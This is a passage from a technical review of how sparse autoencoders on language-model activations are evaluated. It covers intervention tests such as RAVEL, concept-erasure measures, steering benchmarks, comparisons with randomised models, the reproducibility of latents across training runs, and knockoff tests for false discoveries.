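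Bau and colleagues found direct evidence of such gaps in AlexNet's first layer, where raters accepted 82% of the descriptions that people had written for interpretable units, but only 37% of the automatic ones. People could describe the units' patterns, but the data set often had no suitable label for them, so the method assigned the closest one available. For example, it assigned "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

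Labelled categories can also differ from the categories a model learns. Klotz and colleagues found latents matched to "orange upperparts" that fired strongly on birds whose orange feathers were on their underparts. The score counts these activations as errors, even though people can easily recognise "orange" as a concept.

A strong match, especially one that persists when the image is edited, is therefore good evidence that a latent corresponds to a concept. A weak match has several possible explanations, one of which is that the data set has no label for the concept. For example, one of Musil and Mareček's independent components picked out the surnames of famous people called David, which few data sets would label. To find a feature like that, someone has to look at the words or texts that activate it.

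## Interventions that test what a feature does

A latent that matches a labelled concept perfectly may have no effect on what the network does. Suppose French text moves the activation along two perpendicular directions, a and b, and later layers respond only to b. A latent with direction a would pick out French text without error, but deleting it would leave every output unchanged. More generally, a later layer may take the dot product of the activation with some vector r. Changing latent i by δ changes that product by δ(r · dᵢ), where dᵢ is the latent's direction, and this is zero if r and dᵢ are perpendicular. Autointerp scores and concept labels contain no information about r.

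Editing the input, as Klotz and colleagues did with photographs, doesn't test this either. A researcher has to change the latent itself.

### Ablation, swapping and steering

Let x be the activation, hᵢ the value of latent i and dᵢ its direction. The usual interventions replace x with one of these:

- **Ablation:** x − hᵢdᵢ, which removes the latent's contribution.
- **Swapping:** x + (hᵢ′ − hᵢ)dᵢ, where hᵢ′ is the latent's value on a different input.
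- **Steering:** x + αdᵢ, where the researcher chooses the strength α.

If ablating a latent changes the output, the network was using what the latent contributed. The concept may still matter even if the output doesn't change, because several latents may each cover part of it, and ablating one leaves the others in place.

Steering with a high α can push the activation far outside its normal range, so even large effects may be weak evidence of the latent's ordinary role. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, prefer swapping because it only uses values that some real input produces. Swapping can still combine those values in a new way, as when most of an activation comes from a sentence about Paris and one part from a sentence about Tokyo.

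### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact about a thing without changing the others. Its data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. Researchers keep mainly the prompts that the model already answers correctly, so that a wrong answer after the intervention is due to it.

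Karvonen and colleagues apply the test to SAEs as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Paris and a sentence about Tokyo, and encode the activation at each city's name with the SAE.
2. Train a mask that marks which latents to transfer in order to change the country.
3. Give Paris the Tokyo values of the marked latents, decode the result and put it back into the model.
4. Have the model complete "Paris is in the country of" and "People in Paris speak the language".

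The intervention succeeds if the answers are "Japan" and "French". The *cause* score is the share of country prompts for which the model now gives Tokyo's country. The *isolation* score is the share of prompts about another attribute for which it still gives the answer for Paris, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is

(cause + isolation) / 2.

Suppose the country changes on 70% of prompts, the language stays French on 90% and the timezone stays the same on 60%. The cause score is then 0.70, the isolation score is 0.75 and their average is 0.725.

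An intervention can average about 0.5 without separating one fact about a city from another. An intervention that changes nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. Replacing the whole activation with Tokyo's gives roughly the opposite, provided that the activation contains all the facts and the two cities differ on each of them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736 for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Their average, 0.717, is about 43% of the way from 0.5 to a perfect score.

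These figures are means over five training runs with different random seeds. The average of the two parts had a standard deviation of 0.009 between runs, lower than the value of about 0.014 expected if the parts varied independently. Runs in which the swap changed the country more often therefore tended to disturb other facts more, though five runs are too few to establish this.

A perfect score may be impossible for some pairs of attributes. A city's country determines its continent, so if an intervention changed Paris's country to Japan and the model then placed Paris in Asia, the model would be reasoning correctly but the isolation score would fall. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not store two attributes separately, and they consider a failure to separate them informative about how the model organises its knowledge. A low score can therefore result from either the SAE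 or the way the model itself represents the attributes.

The score also depends on how researchers choose the latents. Huang and colleagues chose those that a classifier relied on to predict the attribute, which tests whether latents that correlate with a fact also control it. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained a mask on the results of the swaps. This gives the SAE a better chance of scoring well, but the score doesn't account for how many latents the mask transfers. A high score shows that some group of latents controls the country attribute, but the group may be too large for a person to understand.

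In the original tests on Llama2-7B, the best method learned its directions from the labelled attributes. Huang and colleagues also point out that decoding an SAE's swapped latents replaces the original activation with an imperfect reconstruction, so some of the damage to other facts may come from reconstruction error. Comparisons across models are difficult because, as Chanin notes, the entities and prompts in Karvonen and colleagues' suite are specific to Gemma-2-2B.

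### Removing a concept from a classifier

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) and *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) use ablation instead of swapping. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced both as measures of SAE quality.

SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose a researcher trains a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier will learn a mixture of profession and gender. The researcher then finds the latents most relevant to gender, sets them to zero and measures how well the same classifier recognises professions from the SAE's output. Accuracy should rise if those latents contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

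TPP applies the same idea to several classes. The researcher trains one classifier for each class, such as a profession, and finds the latents most relevant to it. Ablating the latents for "nurse" should make the nurse classifier much worse and leave the others almost unchanged. If all the classifiers start at 95% accuracy and the ablation lowers the nurse classifier to 60% but the others only to 93%, the latents separate the concept well. If it lowers all of them to 70%, the latents contain information that the professions share.

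Karvonen and colleagues argue that ablation is a stricter test of completeness than steering. Raising one latent may be enough to change an output even if twenty latents represent the concept, but removing the concept requires finding all twenty. They ablate between 5 and 500 latents at a time and mostly report results for 20. An SAE can therefore do well on either test even if no single latent matches the concept.

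Neither SCR nor TPP runs the language model after the ablation. Both need only stored activations, the SAE and the classifiers, which makes them fast, but they don't measure the effect on the model's behaviour. In the example of French text, ablating the latent with direction a could ruin a classifier that relied on a, although the model's outputs don't depend on that direction. SCR and TPP therefore test whether concepts are separate in the representation, and a good score doesn't show that the model uses the latents.

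The original version of SCR also had a language-model judge filter the latents for interpretability before ablation. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81. Skipping the filter saves time and mostly preserves the results, but then the procedure doesn't check what individual latents mean. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs reached on average 85% of their final SCR score in the first tenth of training, so the score reflects little of what they learn afterwards.

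### SAE latents against a dictionary built from labels

It's hard to judge an SAE's control over a model without knowing how much control is possible. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) estimate this with a well-understood task. GPT-2 Small reads sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and has to continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the repeated name and its position to rule out "John", then copies the other name.

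Makelov and colleagues describe each sentence by the correct name, the repeated name and the order in which the names first appear. They compute a direction for every value of these attributes. The direction for the answer "Mary", for example, is the average activation over sentences with that answer minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then roughly

overall average + u(correct name) + u(repeated name) + u(order).

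To change the answer from Mary to Alice, they subtract u(Mary) and add u(Alice). They compare this with inserting the actual activation from an otherwise identical sentence about Alice. *Edit accuracy* is the share of cases in which both interventions lead to the same next word.

The edit for an SAE removes one active latent and adds one latent from the other sentence, so it is as small as the edit with labelled directions. One version uses the latents that bring the activation closest to the target, and the other uses the latents whose firing best matches the names, measured by F1.

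A useless dictionary could still score perfectly on edit accuracy. With about 100,000 latents, an SAE could have one for every combination of the two names and their order. Each sentence would then activate a single latent, and swapping it for another would produce a perfect edit by replacing the whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. An edit to one attribute should leave the parts for the other two, but in this SAE it would remove everything.

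Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty did much worse than the labelled directions on this test, and allowing more latents per edit helped only slightly. Gated and TopK SAEs came close to the labelled directions, especially when the researchers picked latents by their effect on the activation. Picking them by their match with the names gave somewhat less control. As a check, Makelov and colleagues repeated the test with an SAE whose decoder stayed at its random starting values, and it did significantly worse.

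The standard SAEs had done well on reconstruction. When the model received their reconstructions instead of its own activations, its output still strongly favored the right name, and deleting the reconstructed part removed most of that advantage. So these SAEs preserved the information needed for the task but didn't divide it into parts that could be changed separately. Reconstruction tests would not have shown this, even on the exact task of interest.

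The success of the TopK SAEs depended on knowledge that researchers usually lack. Makelov and colleagues trained them on sentences from this task and allowed three active latents, the same number as the attributes they had chosen. Standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text gave even less control over the model than standard SAEs trained on the task.

Many latents were also interpretable in this setting, with an F1 above 0.8 for some set of sentences a person could describe. The candidate sets included combinations of attributes and groups of names, which made a high F1 easier to reach. Makelov and colleagues call this part exploratory and conclude mainly that the latents have widely varied interpretations.

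### Swapping names in an almost orthogonal dictionary

If two latents have overlapping directions, changing one also changes the reading along the other. A change of size δ to latent j shifts the reading along direction dₖ by δ(dⱼ · dₖ). Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to reduce this interference by adding a penalty to the SAE's reconstruction loss:

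λ × Σⱼ<ₖ (dⱼ · dₖ)².

This sum covers every pair of latents, whereas OrtSAE penalises a latent's overlap with its nearest neighbour. To save time, each training step uses a random sample of 1,024 of the 65,536 latents.

The penalty can't make all the directions perpendicular, because Gemma 2 2B's activations have only 2,304 dimensions. With 65,536 directions of length 1, the typical overlap between two of them is at least 0.020 (the Welch bound). Random directions already have a typical overlap of 0.021, very close to this minimum.

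Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an existing SAE on mathematical word problems, with and without the penalty. They then placed it inside Gemma 2 2B, froze its decoder and fine-tuned the language model. The model could therefore adapt to the new directions, so the results may not apply to an SAE attached to an unchanged model.

For the main test, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male first names. In 30 word problems, they replaced each name with each of the other 11 by switching off the latent for the original name and adding the direction for the new one, which gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. The accuracy of the answers didn't change significantly. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, this is a limited test of side effects, because the name in a word problem doesn't affect the correct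 answer.

How often the new name appears is closer to a cause score than to an isolation score. Isolation was measured by how much of the original answer survived in the same order and by how far the set of active latents shifted.

| Penalty λ | Original answer kept | Shift in active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

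Swaps were slightly more isolated with the strongest penalty than with no penalty, but less isolated with the weaker penalties. In a smaller test with animals, the share of the answer that survived rose from 0.761 to 0.819 at the strongest penalty. With locations, it hardly changed (0.898 and 0.894), though the active latents shifted less. There is fairly good evidence that swaps became more effective, but weaker evidence that they became more isolated.

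Interpretability didn't change significantly. A language model given a description of a latent picked the matching text from five options 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test used 300 descriptions, so it could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. A drawback of the strongest penalty was that it cut the number of latents the SAE used by about a third.

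Miller and colleagues tested a latent whose description, like the texts that most strongly activated it, was about aquariums and fish tanks. When they replaced the latent for "Mike" with this one, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still solved the problem correctly. In place of a name, the latent acted more like the prefix "aqua" than like the topic of aquariums, an effect its description had missed.

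### Steering and autointerp scores

Steering is meant to bring a concept into a model's answers without making the answers worse. *AxBench* (2025) provides a standard test of this. For example, a model might be asked "where should I visit today?" while a researcher steers it towards the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then marks the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which are including the concept, following the request and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so an answer with marks of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so a model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly gets no credit.

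To steer a model toward a concept with an SAE, the researchers picked the latent that best predicted the concept and increased its value. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on answers that contained it both worked better. SAEs also did worse than several simple methods, including logistic regression, at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

This is strong evidence against SAEs as the default tool for controlling a model, but weaker evidence about whether their latents are meaningful. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so prompting is a very strong baseline. A latent could have exactly the effect its description suggests and still be less effective than a prompt.

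Picking the latent that best predicts a concept may also be a poor way to find one that produces the concept in the model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, select and label latents with a supervised procedure. On the same benchmark, they report steering close to that of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. They call this a partial rebuttal, and it suggests that SAEs contain better latents for steering than the original test used, though finding them requires labelled data.

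Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher autointerp scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels (L0 from about 50 to 820). For each SAE, they computed an autointerp score from 1,000 latents and an AxBench steering score from 100 of them.

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two scores was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher autointerp score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

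Some of this relation may come from sparsity affecting both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation fell to 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative among those with an L0 of about 520 or 820. Each group contained only 15 SAEs, from three language models, so the individual figures are uncertain. Jørgensen and Hansen found evidence that steering with interpretable latents may not require high sparsity.

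Many latents hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues looked for those that do. They amplified one latent at a time and measured the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. They then steered with the latents that caused the largest increases or decreases. This improved steering considerably, even compared with an earlier method that selects latents by their effect on outputs.

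| Language model | All sampled latents | Earlier selection method | Selection by change in token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the earlier method. The scores in the table give an improvement of about 30%, perhaps because the reported figure averages percentages across individual SAEs. Even the best scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

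They also report that the correlation with interpretability vanishes after selection (−0.07). But this is the correlation of autointerp scores with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering scores after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and another from 0.10 to 0.25. The second gains more (150% against 100%), but the first is still better for steering. The result shows that autointerp scores don't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant among the latents that steer best.

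The main correlation alone shows that an autointerp score is a weak guide to steering, which is unsurprising because steering depends on what happens after a latent fires.

### Discovery instead of control

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these disappointing results concern only one kind of use. In steering and concept detection, the researcher names the concept beforehand, and there are many good ways to act on a known concept. They argue that SAEs have an advantage when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for.

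One of their examples is finding out what makes people click on news headlines. A researcher trains an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, selects the latents that predict clicks and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more clicks. In the work they cite, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

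The researcher can then label the headlines for the concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent that misses some headlines about protests would make a poor detector, but the misses do little harm here. It also doesn't matter whether the language model uses the latent, because the hypothesis is about readers.

When the aim is to explain the model itself, a unit's activity is not enough evidence. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", units of a closely related sparse method that represent "rabbit" and words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model had begun the next line. This suggested that the model plans its rhyme. But the model might have represented "rabbit" without using it, so the researchers tested the explanation with interventions, which confirmed it.

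The distinction between discovery and control explains much of the disagreement about SAEs, and Peng, Movva and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts. But checking hypotheses afterwards only catches false ones. If absorption has left a general concept without its own latent, the concept may never appear among the hypotheses.

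## Comparisons with random and untrained controls

A high score is evidence that training produced something only if the score would have been lower without training. Suppose 90% of latents from a trained language model pass some autointerp threshold, and 85% of latents from an untrained one also pass. Seeing a latent pass then multiplies the odds that it came from the trained model by 0.90/0.85, which is only about 1.06.

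Controls test different things depending on which part is random. If the language model or part of an SAE is random, a high score can't be due to anything that part learned. Changing only the SAE's random seed shows which latents depend on the starting values, and comparing latents with random copies shows how many would seem related to a label by chance.

### Untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

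- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Fully randomised:** random values replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix.
- **Randomised except for embeddings:** the same, but the model keeps the trained vectors that represent its input and output tokens.
- **Before training:** the original starting weights.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but each token receives a new random vector every time it occurs.

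The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and then did the fuzzing test with marked tokens.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomised versions. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a randomised model predicts the next word badly with or without an SAE.

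The versions did differ in how many distinct tokens activated a latent, which Heap and colleagues measured by entropy. If a share pₜ of a latent's total activation falls on token t, the entropy is −Σ pₜ ln pₜ. It is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and 2.08 for one that spreads its activation evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

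For example, in the largest model before training, one latent fired on "trainers", whether the word meant sports coaches or shoes. In the fully randomised version, one fired on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Andersen". The trained model also had latents tied to a single token, including one for "Security", but some fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. In the randomised models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower autointerp scores.

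### Why untrained networks have describable latents

Text has structure before any network processes it. Each word is absent from most passages, and whenever it occurs, it normally enters the network as the same vector. Suppose an input is x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …, with few of the strengths z above zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Ww₁) + z₂(Ww₂) + ….

The directions change, but the strengths stay the same, so they are just as sparse. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore still find a direction for "trainers". The noise control breaks the link between a word and its vector, and the scores fall to near chance, which is consistent with this explanation.

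A random network may also create sparse structure of its own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with one hidden layer. SAEs then reached a given explained variance with less activity, even when the input was Gaussian noise. They leave open whether this effect or the structure of the text matters more in language models.

A latent that fires on "trainers" corresponds to something a person can recognise, so a high autointerp score accurately reflects when it fires, but doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction, and don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. This may be because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once,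 is not already a sparse feature of the input.

They recommend routine comparisons with randomised models and new measures of how abstract a latent is. Entropy is only a first attempt at such a measure. The noise control had the highest entropy because its latents fired on unrelated tokens. High entropy therefore suggests abstraction only if the latent also has an accurate description. Even then, a latent for six spellings of one surname would look more abstract by this measure than a latent for a single word with a subtle meaning.

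### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed on artificial data that SAEs can reconstruct well while missing most true features. It also tests SAEs on real activations from a trained language model, using controls that fix or restrict part of the SAE during training. The *frozen decoder* control keeps the latents' directions at their random starting values. The *frozen encoder* control does the same for the weights that determine when each latent fires. The *soft-frozen decoder* control lets the directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

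The paper's main comparison uses layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time:

| Measure | Control | Fully trained | Which control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Autointerp | 0.87 | 0.90 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 | Frozen decoder |
| RAVEL | 0.73 | 0.72 | Soft-frozen decoder |

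The four control scores that the paper says "match" the trained SAEs come from more than one control. Three of them come from the same control, which is much less random than a reader would expect from its name.

If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction, it can be written as 0.8r + 0.6l, where r is the starting direction, l is a perpendicular direction learned in training, and both have length 1 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). If l is close to a true feature, the latent's direction will have a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. This is almost 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations, which is about 0.02.

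The paper argues that these SAEs are very unlikely to find true features, because the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a cosine of 0.8 or more between a starting direction and an arbitrary feature, but a latent can carry information about a feature without aligning that closely with it.

Results with stricter limits help to show how much the learned component matters. In this table, all directions started uniformly at random:

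| Minimum cosine with start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Explained variance and RAVEL scores both drop sharply when the decoder loses its small learned component and is fully frozen. An intervention that does nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder's 0.56 is a small improvement, while the 0.68 reached with a learned component of at most 0.31 is a large one. The small learned component probably accounts for most of the performance.

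Sparse probing hardly depends on the limit because it uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder, and the encoder trains freely in all of these SAEs. The same is true of autointerp. A frozen decoder is therefore a poor control for either test, because the encoder is still learned.

The frozen encoder is the right control for them, and it does clearly worse than the fully trained SAE. About 30% of its latents had an autointerp score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90. The frozen encoder's probing accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. For JumpReLU SAEs, the frozen encoder and frozen decoder versions explained about 60% and 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE. In the paper's sweep over sparsity levels, the BatchTopK versions of these two frozen controls had RAVEL scores between 0.57 and 0.63.

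The frozen encoder still scores 0.64 in sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. Guessing gives 0.5, so random firing patterns achieved more than 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. This makes the trained SAE's score much less impressive than a comparison with guessing alone would suggest. The paper's explanation is that some of the tens of thousands of latents will track a concept by chance, and probing picks the best one.

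On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the controls again came close to the trained SAEs on RAVEL, but the trained SAEs hardly beat an intervention that does nothing. Trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.51 and 0.53, and the controls scored between 0.48 and 0.52. Because the trained SAEs had so little effect on this test, little can be concluded from the controls matching them. Probing was more informative on layer 19, where the trained SAE scored 0.81 and the best control 0.76. On Llama-3-8B, the scores were closer, at 0.77 and 0.75.

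The paper's significance tests also suggest that the differences are real. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Each average comes from only three training runs, so the tests could easily have missed moderate differences in the remaining comparisons.

These results support the paper's stated conclusion, which is narrower than its headline figures suggest. The paper presents the results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It recommends training all three controls alongside any new SAE and examining the gap on each measure separately. Some measures already pass this kind of check. For example, Klotz and colleagues' score for edited images fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE.

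### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can train an SAE several times, changing only its random starting weights. If a latent appears in one run but not another, the data and the training objective alone did not determine it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder weights and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

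By this definition, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The shared fraction was smaller for wider SAEs and grew with longer training.

Ordinary scores can fail to reveal this problem. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched those learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. Yet reconstruction and sparse probing were already close to their full-data levels with the small samples, and autointerp scores sometimes fell as the data grew. Two SAEs trained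 on the same data also learn some different latents, so 29% may not be far below the highest possible match.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. To estimate how reproducible each latent was, they counted how many other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

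Agreement depended on the kind of SAE, and better reconstruction often came with less of it:

| SAE on GPT-2 | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

The unstable share fell with more training at first, but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Choosing between the L1 and TopK SAEs by explained variance would mean picking the less reproducible one.

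Gerasimov and colleagues also applied this test to SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Most of the stable latents disappeared, although the SAEs could still get high scores in the detection test. Reproducibility therefore showed a difference that autointerp did not. The loss of stable latents is slightly surprising if latents in random networks mostly stand for words, because the words are the same in every run. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 latents, so different runs may have covered different words.

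### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important latents in several language models were especially hard to reproduce, though they should be the easiest. They measured a latent's importance by how much setting it to zero worsened the model's next-token predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

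They trace this to *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These values are so large that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied lies along a single direction. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction accurately but can do so in many ways.

Let v be the dominant direction, let e be any direction perpendicular to it, and suppose the activation is 100v. One latent with direction v can represent this at strength 100. Two latents with directions (v + e)/√2 and (v − e)/√2 can also represent it exactly, each at strength 70.7, because their e components cancel. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so its loss is the same for both solutions as long as two latents can be active. If another run uses a different e, the two runs' latents would have a cosine of only about 0.5, too low to count as a match.

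The example also shows why these latents seem so important. Removing the first of the two leaves 50v − 50e, which has only half of the dominant component and adds a large component along e that the original activation didn't contain. In the four models where Delisle and Tan separated the two effects, removing only the part outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage. A large ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents something the model uses, since the damage may come from breaking a cancellation inside the SAE.

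An L1 penalty removes this ambiguity, because the single latent has an L1 norm of 100 and the pair has an L1 norm of 141. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, agreement among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active latents and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction also raised agreement among the top 50, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models with the problem.

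The dominant direction explains much of the disagreement about the most important latents, but not the disagreement across whole dictionaries. After its removal, agreement over all latents stayed between 44% and 68%. The two Gemma-2 models did not have this problem, and SAEs trained on them already shared 87% and 92% of their top 50 latents.

Massive activations also inflate explained variance. If 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, an SAE that reconstructs only that direction explains 99.9% of the total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only two-thirds of the variance outside the dominant direction.

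### Whether reproducible latents are meaningful

Perfect agreement doesn't require any meaning. A network's own neurons are the same every time someone examines them, yet many are polysemantic.

Still, reproducible latents seem to be better on average. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, stable latents had higher detection scores, and perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among them. Of the descriptions of unstable latents, 39% mentioned substrings and 4% mentioned phrases, compared with 11% and 32% for stable latents.

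Gerasimov and colleagues also removed random groups of stable and unstable latents, with four times as many latents in the unstable groups because unstable latents are less active. Removing the stable latents still worsened both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. The unstable latents therefore have a small effect on average, though some may still matter for particular texts.

Delisle and Tan's results on meaning are more mixed. Subtracting the dominant direction clearly raised the autointerp scores of the most important latents in five of the eight models tested and slightly raised them in a sixth, but lowered them in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Average sparse probing accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in every model. The benefit was larger for an intervention meant to make the model switch between "is" and "are". On Pythia-1.4B, the intervention never worked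 with latents from the original top 50, but it worked 32% of the time after they excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking. Both sets of latents came from the same SAE, so the gain came from choosing better latents rather than learning better ones.

A latent that appears in only one run can also be meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. The closest latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and was described as being about characters inside longer words.

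Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing the same part of activation space. Individual directions change from run to run, but together they span nearly the same subspace. The team reproduced this in artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. An unstable latent can therefore point to a real region of activation space even if its exact direction is arbitrary. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce instability, but it doesn't show that the mechanism accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

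Reproducibility is most useful for ruling things out. If a claim about a network depends on a single latent that other runs don't find, the researcher needs other evidence, such as a labelled test or an intervention on the network.

### Knockoff tests for false discoveries

Searching a large dictionary also produces many false positives. If none of 32,768 latents were related to sentiment, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about 1,600 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with *knockoffs*, a statistical method that compares each latent with a random imitation.

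The imitations have to be related to one another, and to the real latents, in the same way as the real latents are related among themselves. The researcher generates them without looking at the labels, so they can't contain any information about the labels that the real latents lack. The test then has three steps:

1. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the real latents and the knockoffs together.
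2. For each latent, compute W, the absolute weight of the real latent minus that of its knockoff.
3. Select latents with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies (1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

If a latent adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The method guarantees that the share of false discoveries is at most q on average over repeated uses, but any particular selection could contain a higher share.

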